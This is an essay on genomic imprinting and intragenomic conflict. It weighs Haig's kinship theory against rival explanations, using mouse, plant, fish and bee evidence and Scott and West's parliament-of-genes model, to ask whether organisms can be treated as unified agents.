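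It is uncertain what ends the escalation. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (2025) reports the usual view that, unless some mechanism constrains the conflict, it stops only when it interferes intolerably with other traits. If so, the harm from escalation determines the outcome, and the organism's own optimum has no special influence on it.

Wilkins and Haig (2001), in *Genomic imprinting of two antagonistic loci*, modelled a growth factor and a suppressor evolving together. As parental conflict predicts, the father's copy of the growth factor and the mother's copy of the suppressor were the active ones. Comparisons across mammals offer some evidence about how such a pair arose. In platypuses and echidnas, the IGF2 receptor lacks the site that binds IGF2, and the receptor's gene is not imprinted. In marsupials such as opossums, the receptor has the site and its gene is imprinted. The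 gene therefore seems to have become imprinted only in lineages where the receptor could restrain growth by binding IGF2.

### Testing the theory on mouse growth

*Igf2* gave the first clear test. Thomas DeChiara, Elizabeth Robertson and Argiris Efstratiadis disabled the gene in mouse embryonic stem cells and bred mice that carried the broken copy. Pups that inherited it from their father weighed about 60 per cent as much as their normal littermates, while those that inherited it from their mother grew normally. Pups with two broken copies were no smaller than those with only a broken paternal copy. The two kinds of pup with one broken copy have the same genes, so comparing them isolates the effect of which parent the copy came from.

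Disabling *Igf2r* had the opposite effect. Lau and colleagues found in 1994 that pups inheriting a disabled copy from their mother were 25 to 30 per cent heavier than normal and mostly died around birth, while those inheriting it from their father were healthy. The receptor carries IGF2 into the cell to be broken down, so IGF2 builds up without it.

If excess IGF2 kills mice that lack the IGF2 receptor, removing IGF2 as well should save them. Ludwig and colleagues bred mice lacking both and reported in 1996 that they survived. Mice without the IGF2 receptor also survived if they lacked a different receptor, IGF1R, through which IGF2 stimulates growth. The imprinted genes for IGF2 and its receptor therefore have opposite effects on the same process, and the damage from losing the receptor depends on IGF2.

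The receptor also transports enzymes that cells use to break down waste, so some of the abnormal growth in the knockouts might come from losing that function. *Maternal transmission of an Igf2r domain 11* addressed this with a mutation that changes a single amino acid where the receptor binds IGF2. Pups that inherited it from their mother still overgrew, and some died. In *Maternal Transmission of a Humanised Igf2r Allele*, Hughes, Frago and colleagues (2013) inserted a long stretch of the human gene's coding sequence into the mouse gene. This lowered the amount of receptor, and the resulting deaths around birth again depended on *Igf2*.

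*Grb10* is another suppressor active from the mother's copy in most of the body. Charalambous and colleagues reported in 2003 that pups without a working maternal copy were about 30 per cent larger than normal at birth. The gene is also active in the mother's mammary tissue, again from the copy she inherited from her own mother. Úbeda and Gardner (2015), in *Mother and Offspring in Conflict*, discuss an experiment that disabled it in the pup, the mother or both:

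| *Grb10* disabled in | Weight of pup |
|---|---|
| Pup only | Large |
| Mother only | Small |
| Both | Normal |

Úbeda and Gardner interpret *Grb10* as reducing the pup's demand for milk and increasing the mother's supply. Each effect can evolve through differences in relatedness, because a mother's tissue contains genes from her father as well as from her mother. But their explanation of the mother's supply holds only if females are more closely related through their fathers than through their mothers to the other pups they nurse. They present this as a prediction still to be tested. The researchers who ran the experiment thought its results favoured a rival theory, in which imprinting helps mother and pup to match.

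Other mouse genes show the same division. *Imprinting as Basis for Complex Evolutionary Novelties in Eutherians* lists *Dlk1* and *Peg1*, as well as *Igf2*, among the growth promoters active from the father's copy, and *H19*, *Grb10* and *Cdkn1c* among the suppressors active from the mother's copy. According to *Cdkn1c (p57Kip2) is the major regulator of embryonic growth*, *Cdkn1c* is the most important suppressor of growth in its cluster of imprinted genes.

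If the direction of imprinting were random with respect to growth, these six genes and *Igf2r* would all match the theory about once in 128 cases. The match is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because reviewers choose illustrative examples and several of these genes are neighbours under shared control. It still gives the theory some support, since Haig and Westoby set the theory out before anyone identified the first imprinted mouse genes. The knockouts show which way each gene pushes growth, but not how much a larger pup harms its later siblings, which is the other half of Haig's calculation.

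### Growth disorders in people

In humans, errors in imprinting can alter the balance without changing the DNA sequence. Children with Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome grow too large before birth, often have an enlarged tongue, and have a higher risk of certain childhood tumours. Most cases involve a region of chromosome 11 that contains *IGF2* and *CDKN1C*, the human versions of the mouse genes. In some children, both copies of the region carry the paternal pattern of marks, so both copies of *IGF2* are active. About half have lost a maternal mark that normally keeps *CDKN1C* switched on, so they have too little of this growth suppressor.

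Silver–Russell syndrome is nearly the opposite condition. Affected children are small at birth and stay small. In a third or more of them, the father's copy of *IGF2* has lost the nearby methyl groups that allow it to be active, so both copies behave like the mother's and the fetus makes too little IGF2. A smaller group inherits both copies of chromosome 7 from the mother. That chromosome carries *GRB10*, but researchers have not settled which gene on it is responsible.

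Excess paternal expression thus produces a large baby and excess maternal expression a small one, as Haig's theory predicts. *Growth Restriction and Genomic Imprinting* warns, however, that some genes have different imprinting patterns in different mammals, so results from mice do not always apply to people. Most people, for example, seem to have two active copies of *IGF2R*. Nobody claims that selection favoured these disorders, but they reveal opposing effects that usually balance.

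### Seeds and their food supply

Flowering plants evolved imprinting independently of mammals. In *Different yet similar*, Pires and Grossniklaus (2014) connect both origins with mothers feeding their embryos after fertilisation. By contrast, *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases* reports that the genes tested in chickens and in egg-laying mammals (platypuses and echidnas) are active from both copies. A hen puts the yolk into the egg before fertilisation, so a chick's paternal genes cannot draw more of it from her.

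A seed's food passes through the endosperm, a tissue that nourishes the embryo and dies without offspring. One sperm fertilises the egg, and a second, genetically identical sperm joins two maternal nuclei to form the endosperm. The endosperm therefore has two maternal sets of chromosomes and one paternal set, with the same alleles as the embryo. If half of a plant's other seeds have a different father, the average relatedness of the endosperm's three sets to the other seeds is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the embryo's two sets. An endosperm without imprinting would therefore evolve to draw slightly less from the mother than is best for the embryo.

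Crosses between plants with different numbers of chromosome sets can change the balance of maternal and paternal sets in the endosperm. Scott and colleagues crossed thale cress plants that had two sets with plants that had four. When the father had four, the endosperm had two maternal and two paternal sets, and the seeds were heavier than normal. When the mother had four, the endosperm had four maternal sets and one paternal set, and the seeds were lighter. The embryos had three sets in both cases, and the lighter seeds had more sets in the endosperm (five rather than four), so the total amount of DNA cannot explain the difference in weight.

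The first imprinted gene found in thale cress, *MEDEA*, fits this explanation. The mother's copy is active and restrains growth in the developing seed. Seeds that inherit a broken copy from their mother overgrow and abort, whatever copy the father supplies. Thale cress now mostly fertilises itself, which makes a seed's maternal and paternal genes almost equally related to the plant's other seeds. Any conflict that produced its imprinting therefore probably dates from when its ancestors outcrossed.

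### Why fair transmission is not enough for Okasha

Imprinting challenges Okasha's condition in a way that sperm-killing chromosomes do not. Fair meiosis and the other mechanisms he credits with suppressing conflict can all work perfectly in a fetus whose maternal and paternal genes favour different birth weights. A paternal copy of *Igf2* that increases growth gets into no more of the animal's eggs or sperm than the maternal copy does. Both copies gain equally when the animal reproduces, and their interests differ only over how much its siblings should lose as a result of its growth.

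The within-organism term of the Price equation is zero here, and selection acts between organisms through their effects on kin. Gardner and Grafen's proof for groups with repressed competition does not establish that the fetus is an agent, because it assumes that one group's traits do not affect another group's success, whereas a fetus that takes more from its mother does affect its siblings.

Suppression is also harder to evolve with imprinting than with sex-chromosome drive. When a fly's X chromosome destroys Y-bearing sperm, it lowers the fitness of almost every gene in the fly, so selection across the genome favours suppressing it. In the growth example, half of the fetus's gene copies are maternal and half paternal. An unimprinted gene elsewhere in the genome would evolve to push growth back towards 8, because selection on it averages over maternal and paternal copies. But if that gene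 became imprinted, it too would evolve towards 6 or 12.

The case also separates two versions of Okasha's condition that usually go together. The first requires that an organism's traits evolved because they contribute to its fitness, and the second requires that its genes have the same interests. Before imprinting evolves, the fetus meets the first because it gets the 8 units of growth factor that suit it, but fails the second because the best amount is not the same for all its genes. The second version would exclude every mammal whose mother might change mates, even if all its traits served it well. The first is the more reasonable test, but it requires biologists to examine how genes are expressed as well as how they are transmitted.

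They also cannot rely on the trait alone. Suppose escalation stopped when the fetus made 30 units of growth factor and 22 of suppressor. Its net growth would be 8, the organism's optimum, and its birth weight would look like the work of a single agent. But this weight would have evolved through a wasteful stalemate between maternal and paternal genes, so it would still fail Okasha's condition.

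## Do rival explanations of imprinting fit the evidence better?

An imprinted growth gene counts against treating an organism as a single agent only if Haig's kinship theory correctly explains the imprinting. According to other explanations, imprinting benefits the organism itself or is a by-product of something else.

The explanations agree that imprinting evolves when selection favours different levels of activity for the two copies of a gene, but differ over why selection would do so. *The coadaptation theory for genomic imprinting* (O'Brien and Wolf, 2017) takes the shared premise from a 2014 review by Patten and others. *Regulatory links between imprinted genes* contrasts the two leading theories. In Haig's theory, imprinting sets how much of a gene's product the animal makes, while in its main rival, the coadaptation theory, imprinting selects which of two alleles the animal uses.

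### Ways that imprinting could arise without conflict

*A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting* (Wolf and Hager, 2006) starts from evidence that young animals often do best when their traits fit their mother's. Young mice, for example, receive more from mothers of the same strain as their own mother. A pup that uses only the gene copy from its mother is more likely to use an allele that she uses too.

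Suppose alleles A and B are equally common. An animal scores +1 if it uses only A, −1 if it uses only B, and 0 if it uses both. Mothers use both their copies, and a pup's fitness is 1 plus 0.2 times its score times its mother's score.

| Copy active in the pup | Average fitness if the mother has two identical copies | Average fitness of all pups |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Mother's only | 1.2 | 1.10 |
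| Father's only | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Half of all mothers carry both alleles and score 0, so the product is 0 whatever their pups do. The other half have two identical copies, and a pup that uses only the copy from its mother always matches her. Silencing the father's copy therefore raises average fitness from 1.05 to 1.10. The silenced copy also benefits, because it still has a 50% chance of entering each of the pup's eggs or sperm.

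The advantage requires two alleles. If A had replaced B everywhere, every pup would match its mother whichever copy it used. In O'Brien and Wolf's model, the strength of selection for imprinting is proportional to the product of the two alleles' frequencies, so it is about 25 times weaker when one allele is at 1 per cent than when both are equally common. Haig's main objection, in *Coadaptation and conflict, misconception and muddle* (2014), is that matching usually requires lasting variation, whereas conflict does not. He therefore considers conflict the more plausible explanation of imprinting conserved between species, such as that of *Igf2* in mice and people.

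Wolf and Hager concede that selection for matching tends to remove variation, but reply that natural populations have plenty of it. O'Brien and Wolf add that social interactions may help keep several alleles in a population. In the example above, however, these interactions would reduce variation, because the more common allele is matched more often and so becomes even more common.

Day and Bonduriansky (2004) propose a different explanation in *Intralocus sexual conflict can drive the evolution of genomic imprinting*. Some alleles help one sex and harm the other. In voles, according to *Epigenetics and Sex-Specific Fitness*, selection favours high testosterone in males and opposes it in females. Suppose an allele that helps males makes up 60 per cent of the copies in breeding males and 40 per cent in breeding females. A son who uses only his father's copy has the helpful allele 60 per cent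 of the time, compared with 40 per cent if he uses only his mother's. Daughters do better using their mother's copy.

*Sex dependent imprinting effects on complex traits in mice* derives the corresponding prediction for growth genes, that the father's copy should be active in sons and the mother's in daughters. It reports imprinting effects that differ between male and female mice. This is the right kind of pattern, but the explanation also needs evidence that selection acts on those genes in opposite directions in the two sexes. *Igf2* fits less easily, since the father's copy promotes growth in both sons and daughters. Day and Bonduriansky's theory can explain this only if the sons' gain outweighs the daughters' loss.

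*Selfish conflict underlies RNA-mediated parent-of-origin effects* describes the hypothesis that imprinting evolved from the methylation that cells use to silence viruses and parasitic DNA. Many imprinted genes in plants lie close to transposable elements, and the imprinting of the mouse gene *Rasgrf1* depends on small RNAs that direct methylation to one of these elements. This defence hypothesis need not compete with kinship theory, which presupposes some mechanism that already makes a gene's maternal and paternal copies differ. Defence could have supplied the first differences, and conflict could have determined which ones lasted. But defence alone cannot explain the imprinting of growth genes, because the active copy would then depend on where parasitic DNA happened to land and whether eggs or sperm silenced it, regardless of whether the gene speeds or slows growth.

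The last proposal is that imprinting stops unfertilised eggs from developing. An embryo with two maternal sets of chromosomes has no active copy of any gene that works only when it comes from the father, so it dies. But a single essential gene of that kind would be enough to do this. The proposal doesn't explain why a hundred or more genes are imprinted, or why many of them are active only when they come from the mother.

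| Explanation | Copy that should be active | Are the two copies' interests opposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Depends on whether the gene takes from relatives or spares them | Yes |
| Coadaptation | The one more likely to match the social partner's | No |
| Opposite selection in the sexes | Father's in sons, mother's in daughters | No |
| Defence against foreign DNA | Whichever one the egg or sperm left unsilenced | No |
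| Block on unfertilised eggs | Father's, for at least one essential gene | No |

Ashbrook and Hager (2013), in *Empirical testing of hypotheses about the evolution of genomic imprinting in mammals*, warn that these models are hard to test against each other because they make different assumptions about which traits imprinted genes affect. The useful cases are those where two explanations apply to the same gene or animals.

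### Placentas and seeds

Wolf and Hager's strongest evidence was a surplus of genes active from the mother's copy. At the time, every mouse gene known to be imprinted only in the placenta, apart from those on the sex chromosomes, was active from that copy. Coadaptation theory predicts such a surplus where mother and young interact most closely. Kinship theory predicts that some imprinted genes will be active from the mother's copy and others from the father's, in no particular proportion.

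A placental fish provides an independent case of imprinting. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish*, studied *Poeciliopsis prolifica*, whose newborns have seven times the dry mass of the egg at fertilisation. They inbred two lines, crossed them in both directions and measured how much placental RNA came from each line's version of a gene. They counted a gene as a candidate only if the same parent's copy was more active in both crosses, which rules out genes for which one line's version is more active whichever parent it comes from.

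A loose filter gave 650 transcripts with a maternal bias and 73 with a paternal one. Requiring a significant difference in each cross left 71 maternal and 35 paternal genes, which reduced the maternal-to-paternal ratio from about 9:1 to 2:1. Maternal RNA left over from the egg could inflate the count of 650, although Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely to last that late in development.

They favour parental conflict, for two reasons. First, most of the genes are imprinted only in the placenta. Of the 84 that code for proteins, 14 met the same criteria in the embryo's body. Second, two neighbouring genes, *dpp4* and *gcga*, form a pair like *Igf2* and *Igf2r*. In mammals, the product of *gcga* limits the transport of nutrients to the fetus, and the product of *dpp4* inactivates the *gcga* product. In the fish, the father's copy of *dpp4* and the mother's copy of *gcga* are the more active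 ones.

The first reason does not distinguish between the theories, because Wolf and Hager also expected more imprinting where the mother has a greater effect on her young. The pair of genes is better evidence, though nobody has yet shown that they have these effects in fish. The 29 protein-coding genes with a paternal bias are also hard for coadaptation to explain, because the embryo would have to benefit from differing from its mother at each one.

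Poeciliid fish have evolved placentas at least nine times, so researchers can repeat the count in other species. Kinship theory, unlike coadaptation theory, predicts that maternal and paternal genes will oppose each other most strongly where a female's young have several fathers.

Plants allow a sharper test, because kinship theory predicts how hybrids should fail when the parents have different mating habits. *Unveiling the imprinted dance* lists conflict, defence and coadaptation as candidate explanations of imprinting in plants, and includes the separation of species among imprinting's effects. Suppose that in an outcrossing population, conflict has escalated until the father's copy of a growth-factor gene makes 30 units in each seed and the mother's copy of a suppressor gene makes 24. A population that has long fertilised itself has almost no conflict, so suppose that there each parent's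 copy of the growth-factor gene makes 4 units and neither parent's copy of the suppressor gene makes any.

If the outcrosser is the father, the hybrid seed has 34 units of growth factor and no suppressor. If the outcrosser is the mother, the seed has 4 units of growth factor and 24 of suppressor, and it barely grows. Coadaptation predicts that a hybrid may be poorly matched to its mother, but not that seeds should overgrow when the outcrosser supplies the pollen. If hybrids fail because small RNAs no longer match the transposable elements they silence, the failures should follow the distribution of those elements, whatever the parents' mating habits. The thale cress crosses that doubled one parent's chromosome sets do not distinguish between these explanations because they did not compare mating habits.

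### Egg-laying workers in bees

When a honeybee colony loses its queen, some workers lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Each of a worker's gene copies has a one-half chance of being in each of her sons. Its chance of being in a sister's son depends on which parent it came from. A maternal copy has a one-half chance of being in a sister, and so a one-quarter chance of being in that sister's son. A paternal copy is certain to be in a sister with the same father, because male bees have only one set of chromosomes and pass the same genes to all their daughters. A sister with a different father does not carry that copy by descent.

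Suppose that for each son a worker raises, the colony loses some number of her sisters' sons. The table gives the threshold below which selection favours laying.

| | Maternal copy | Paternal copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sisters have different fathers | 2 | No limit |
| Sisters have the same father | 2 | 1 |

Honeybee queens mate with many males, so most workers in a colony are half-sisters and fit the first row. Genes that promote laying should be active from the father's copy. In species whose queens mate once, the prediction reverses. For any trait that works better when workers match, coadaptation should produce the opposite result in both cases, because it favours the copy through which workers are more closely related.

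The honeybee results conflict. *A Search for Parent-of-Origin Effects on Honey Bee Gene Expression* (Kocher, Tsuruda and colleagues, 2015) reports a bias towards the mother's copy in crosses made in both directions between subspecies. Later work showed that incompatibility between the subspecies had influenced this result. Galbraith and colleagues (2016) crossed European with Africanised honeybees and examined workers from colonies without queens or brood. According to *Parent of origin gene expression in the bumblebee, Bombus terrestris*, they found that fathers' copies were more active in workers that laid than in sterile ones, and most of all in reproductive tissue, as Haig's theory predicts. The bumblebee paper adds that the disagreement between the two honeybee studies weakens their support for the theory.

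The same paper also claims support from bumblebees, and *Lack of parent-of-origin effects in Nasonia jewel wasp* found no parent-of-origin effects in a wasp that has no workers. Both results fit kinship theory, but the wasp result is weak evidence because most rival theories would also predict no imprinting there. Zhang and colleagues note that biologists still debate whether the bee patterns depend on a mechanism like the one in mammals.

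### Female mice that nurse each other's pups

The most direct dispute between the two main theories is over *Grb10*, whose maternal copy lowers a pup's demand for milk and raises a nursing mother's supply. *Developmental Programming Mediated by Complementary Roles of Imprinted Grb10* reports the knockout experiment on mothers and pups and presents the results as evidence for coadaptation, but does not rule out the alternatives.

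Úbeda and Gardner object that complementary effects also arise under conflict. They add that coadaptation requires unusually large pups to be less fit than average ones, which the *Grb10* experiment did not show, and that heavier pups may well do better. The requirement is not far-fetched, since Wolf and Hager had pointed out that human babies of intermediate weight have the highest fitness, but the experiment can't confirm it because it measured weight rather than fitness.

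Coadaptation had a larger problem at first, because a pup is equally likely to inherit either of its mother's copies, so silencing one of hers does not improve the match. O'Brien and Wolf solved this by extending the theory to other relatives, since female mice often share a nest with kin and nurse each other's young. If a nurse and the pup's mother are half-sisters with the same mother, the pup's maternal copy has a one-in-four chance of matching the nurse's maternal copy and no chance of matching her paternal one. The match is best when pup and nurse both use only their maternal copies, as they do with *Grb10*. If the two females are full sisters, selection favours no imprinting in the nurse.

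The theories therefore require opposite patterns of relatedness in mouse nests. Coadaptation can explain *Grb10* in the mammary gland only if nurses are more closely related to other females' pups through their mothers than through their fathers, while Úbeda and Gardner's kinship explanation requires the reverse. Genetic samples from wild nests could decide between the two, although O'Brien and Wolf warn that both predictions rest on untested assumptions about the gene and about communal care. In *Coadaptation between Mother and Offspring*, Wolf, Cowley and Ward (2015) also argue that kinship theory should not be the default explanation whenever somebody can construct a scenario that fits it. Their objection is fair, since Úbeda and Gardner inferred the relatedness pattern from the result it was meant to explain.

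Two other genes, *Peg1* and *Peg3*, make the difficulty worse. Both are active from the father's copy. *Genomic imprinting and its effects on postnatal growth and adult metabolism* reports that mothers in which either gene is disrupted build poorer nests, care less for their pups and release milk poorly, and that fewer of their pups survive even when the pups are normal. Like *Grb10* in the mammary gland, these genes increase how much a mother provides for her pups. Úbeda and Gardner's reasoning implies that a gene of this type should be active from the father's copy only if females are more closely related through their mothers than through their fathers to the pups they help, but their explanation of *Grb10* requires females to be more closely related to those pups through their fathers.

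Both cannot be true of the same females helping the same pups. Kinship theory could still explain all three genes if they affected different relatives, or if selection acted on *Peg1* and *Peg3* in the pup and their imprinting persisted into adulthood. *Developmental Programming* made the second suggestion about *Grb10*, in support of coadaptation. Either explanation would need its own evidence.

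### Imprinted genes in the adult brain

In the brain, only the father's copy of *Grb10* is active. Early work suggested that it restrains social dominance. Males without it were more likely to win the tube test, in which two mice meet in a narrow tube and one has to back out, and they trimmed their cage-mates' whiskers more often. *Territorial Behavior and Social Stability in the Mouse* reports that males with twice the usual brain activity of *Cdkn1c*, which is expressed from the mother's copy, also won more often. Losing the activity of a paternally expressed gene and increasing that of a maternally expressed one had the same effect, as we would expect if the two kinds of gene had opposite effects on behaviour.

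The dominance result has not held up well. Rienecker, Chavasse and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed analysis of paternal knockout Grb10 mice suggests effects on stability*, pointed out that the original males had lived alone before the test, and isolation changes the brain and aggression. They housed mice in fours, two with the paternal copy and two without, and tested both sexes at two, six and ten months. Mice without the copy won no more often than mice with it, against either strangers or cage-mates. At two months, males without the copy won 70 per cent of their scent-marking contests, but the result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

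Rienecker and colleagues then isolated other mice for 30 days, as in the first study. Males without the paternal copy won only 22 per cent of 27 contests, the opposite of the original finding, while the females' results went in the other direction from the males'. The clearest effect was on the hierarchy in cages with both types of mouse, where three measures of rank that normally agree disagreed.

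Dent, Humby and colleagues (2018) report a more promising result, on patience, in *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict*. They let mice choose between a small drink of condensed milk after one second and a drink twice as large after 1, 8 or 16 seconds. Mice without the paternal copy of *Grb10* chose the larger drink more often than normal mice. The researchers had earlier found that mice without the maternal copy of *Nesp*, which is active in many of the same brain regions, were more impulsive than normal. Neither change affected how well mice could stop a movement they had begun, which was tested separately. Dent and colleagues call this the first direct evidence that intragenomic conflict affects adult behaviour.

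That claim is too strong. The difference between the groups was already present when both drinks came after one second, and it did not grow significantly with the delay, although it vanished in sessions where the delays were always equal. More importantly, two genes chosen because they might oppose each other would do so about half the time by chance, and nobody has measured how much a mouse's impatience harms its relatives, which must be known before kinship theory can predict which parent's copy should favour waiting. *Mice lacking paternal expression of imprinted Grb10 are risk‐takers* (Dent, Rienecker and colleagues, 2020) reports that mice without the paternal copy also took more risks when exposed to a predator's smell, but explored a new place no more readily than other mice. The effect on kin was not measured here either.

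In 2008, Bernard Crespi and Christopher Badcock extended kinship theory to human mental disorders. Their imprinted-brain hypothesis proposes that a developmental bias towards paternally active genes leads towards autism, and a bias towards maternally active genes leads towards psychosis. Prader–Willi syndrome gives some support, because people who have it through inheriting both copies of chromosome 15 from their mother have a high rate of psychosis. Studies of common genetic variants fit less well. If the disorders were opposites, variants that raise the risk of one should lower the risk of the other, but these studies find a slightly positive overlap between autism and schizophrenia. Neither finding bears much on why imprinting evolved, because a disorder can show in which direction a gene affects the brain without showing whether that effect ever benefited one copy of the gene at the expense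 of the other.

Ågren and Patten say that the novel predictions biologists made by treating maternal and paternal genes as opposed parties have been "largely upheld". That is a reasonable summary for growth before birth, but for adult behaviour, researchers have mostly shown that imprinted genes have effects and then looked for relatives who might gain or lose from them.

### What depends on the explanation

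Different imprinted genes may have different explanations. Wolf and Hager allow that kinship theory may explain imprinting in genes such as *Igf2*, which control the transfer of resources, and *Genomic Imprinting in Animals* argues that very different animals have reused similar machinery for different needs. Okasha's condition therefore has to be applied gene by gene.

Where conflict explains the imprinting, unity of purpose fails for the trait concerned. Where coadaptation explains it, silencing one copy makes the pup fitter and both copies share the gain, so a biologist can say that the pup is trying to suit its mother. Unity of purpose also holds for the nurse in O'Brien and Wolf's model. Her silent paternal copy gains nothing when an unrelated pup thrives, but it loses nothing either, and Gardner and Úbeda define conflict as one gene gaining where the other loses.

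Opposite selection in the sexes is a mixed case. If the father's copy is active in sons and the mother's in daughters, each animal gets the version more likely to suit it. If the father's copy is active in both sexes because sons gain more than daughters lose, no gene in a daughter's body gains at another's expense, but she has a trait that evolved because it benefited her brothers, not because it contributed to her own fitness.

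An experiment could separate the two main theories at a single gene by changing the amount of its product without changing the allele, and then changing the allele without changing the amount. Kinship theory requires the first change to affect relatives. More product from a growth gene, for example, should raise a pup's lifetime reproduction and lower that of its mother's later young, and the loss should fall in the range where maternal and paternal interests diverge. Coadaptation requires the second change to matter, with a pup doing better on a given allele when its mother expresses the same one. It also requires wild populations to have kept at least two such alleles. If nearly every wild mouse has long carried the same version of an imprinted gene, matching between mother and pup cannot be what keeps one copy silent.

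## How much internal conflict can the agent view tolerate?

Some male flies destroy half their sperm, which benefits one chromosome, and a fetus may grow to a size that suits only its paternal genes. Biologists would have to stop describing organisms as agents if most traits of most organisms evolved this way, but they could treat these cases as rare exceptions if nearly every trait resembled the swallow's migration. Which is closer to the truth depends on how much of a conflict remains after the rest of the genome has responded to it.

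### Leigh's parliament of genes

In *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971), the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority usually prevails. A selfish genetic element leaves extra copies of itself but lowers its carrier's fitness, so nearly all the carrier's other genes leave fewer copies. A mutation in any of those genes will tend to spread if it blocks the element. Because thousands of genes lose from the element and only a few gain, mutations that block it can arise in many more places than mutations that help it. Leigh later called the genes that gain from distorting a trait a "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth".

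The comparison is loose, because genes neither vote nor coordinate. Each suppressor spreads for the ordinary reason that organisms carrying it leave more offspring.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, by Thomas Scott and Stuart West, grew out of a narrower puzzle about sex ratios. Biologists predict sex ratios accurately by assuming that parents maximise their own fitness, even though the sex chromosomes of many species carry genes that distort the sex ratio. Scott and West found that these genes generally could not shift the ratio much. They then got similar results for two very different conflicts, one between a bacterium's chromosome and its plasmids (small pieces of DNA that can move between cells), and one between an imprinted gene for helping relatives and the unimprinted genes around it. After studying these three cases, they built a general model.

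### A distorter and its suppressor

Scott and West start from a population in which every organism has the trait value that maximises its fitness. A new allele, the distorter, shifts the trait by an amount *k*. An organism with one copy passes the distorter to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring instead of half, but the shift reduces its number of offspring by a proportion *c*. Both *t* and *c* increase with *k*. The distorter spreads if

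*c* < *t*(1 − *c*),

which means that it gains more offspring through biased transmission than it loses through its carrier's lower fitness. It then keeps spreading until every organism has two copies. By that time no rival allele remains for it to displace, so its transmission advantage is worth nothing, but every organism still bears the cost.

The suppressor is an allele on another chromosome. It blocks the distorter completely, is active only in organisms that carry the distorter, and lowers their fitness by a proportion *s*. While it is rare, its frequency changes by a factor of (1 − *s*)/(1 − *c*) each generation, so it spreads if suppression lowers fitness less than distortion does. In some of their simulations, Scott and West set *t* = *k*, *c* = *k*/2 and *s* = 0.1. The table applies these values to distorters of three strengths.

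| Strength of distorter (*k*) | Share of offspring that receive it from a parent with one copy | Fitness cost to the organism | Change in a rare suppressor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 5% | −5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 15% | +6% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 30% | +29% |

A weak distorter survives but does little harm. A stronger one does more harm, but the greater the harm, the faster a suppressor spreads.

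If the suppressor is active only in organisms that carry the distorter, selection eventually eliminates the distorter, because suppression lowers those organisms' fitness and they pass the distorter to only half their offspring. If the suppressor is always active, it lowers fitness just as much in organisms without the distorter, and the distorter can stay in the population without any effect. A cross with another population could then expose it, as in thale cress.

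### Why weak distorters do not stay weak

No suppressor spreads against a distorter of strength 0.1, but selection favours stronger distorters. Suppose every organism carries this distorter and a mutant version of strength 0.15 appears. The mutant lowers fitness by a further 2.5 percentage points, but an organism with one copy of each version passes the mutant to 52.5 per cent of its offspring. The mutant's frequency therefore rises by about 2 per cent a generation, and it soon replaces the original. Slightly stronger mutants then replace it in the same way. Once strength passes 0.2, distortion lowers fitness more than suppression does, and a suppressor can spread.

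Without suppressors, a distorter's strength would keep rising towards a target at which one more step would harm the distorter as much as help it. With these values the target is *k* = 1, at which the distorter is passed to all the offspring but halves their number. Distorters would escape suppression only if their target harmed the organism less than suppression would. Selection acts on each step regardless of where the series leads, so it tends to drive distorters into the range where suppressors eliminate them.

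Scott and West argue that real suppressors reduce their carriers' fitness very little. *Nmy*, which suppresses the fly driver *Dox*, probably has almost no fitness cost. If this cost, *s*, is tiny, then no single distorter can do more than a tiny amount of harm for long.

But even if each distorter can do only a little harm, their combined harm can be large. Suppose a suppressor reduces fitness by 1 per cent, and an organism carries 20 distorters, each of which affects a different trait and reduces fitness by 0.9 per cent. Selection would not favour a suppressor that blocks only one of them. If their effects on fitness multiply, the organism loses about 17 per cent of its fitness. Scott and West's model of several distorters does not cover this case, because its distorters all act on the same trait and only the strongest determines that trait's value.

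### How often a minority gets its way

A suppressor can spread only after a mutation has produced it, and until then the distorter acts unopposed. Scott and West's second model takes this delay into account. New distorters arise at random positions within the cabal, which makes up a fraction *θ* of the genome, and suppressors arise in the remaining 1 − *θ*. Suppose the genome has a million positions, 4 per cent of them in the cabal, and each position has a 1 in 100 billion chance per generation of producing a distorter or suppressor. A new distorter then appears about every 2.5 million generations, and its suppressor follows about 104,000 generations later. The trait is therefore distorted about 4 per cent of the time.

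In general, the average distortion is

*k* × *θρ*_D / ((1 − *θ*)*ρ*_S),

where *ρ*_D and *ρ*_S are the chances per position of producing a distorter and a suppressor. The size of the genome cancels out, because a larger genome produces more of both, and so does the overall mutation rate. The ratio of *ρ*_D to *ρ*_S does not. The last column of the table shows what happens if suppressors are ten times harder to produce than distorters.

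| Cabal | Share of genes, as Scott and West estimate it | Time distorted if *ρ*_D = *ρ*_S | Time distorted if *ρ*_S is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| X chromosomes and mitochondria in women | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| Plasmids in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* | 3.6% | 4% | 37% |

The result for small cabals therefore depends on how readily suppressors evolve. In some cases they seem to evolve easily. *Nmy* is a copy of the driver it silences, and plants have hundreds of PPR genes from which a restorer can evolve. But the mouse *t* haplotype still drives strongly despite its age, which suggests that effective suppressors do not always evolve easily.

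The model also defines the organism's interest as that of the majority of its genes, so a cabal can never exceed half the genome. Haig rejects this definition in *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014). He accepts that biologists can treat an organism as an optimiser where its genes agree, but argues that imprinting and recombination divide the genome so finely that in some dealings with kin no faction has a majority. He proposes thinking of the individual as an arbiter among competing interests. For a trait such as fetal growth, the two views may differ little, because most genes are unimprinted and selection on them favours the same compromise that an arbiter would reach. The majority view fails if nearly all the genes that affect the trait are imprinted, because then few unimprinted genes can produce a suppressor.

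### What the fly data support

Several findings in *Drosophila* match Scott and West's predictions. Populations of *D. simulans* with stronger sex-ratio distorters have stronger suppression. In laboratory populations of *D. simulans* and *D. mediopunctata*, a driving X chromosome led to the evolution of suppressors. In the wild, a driving X has sometimes become rarer after it was completely suppressed.

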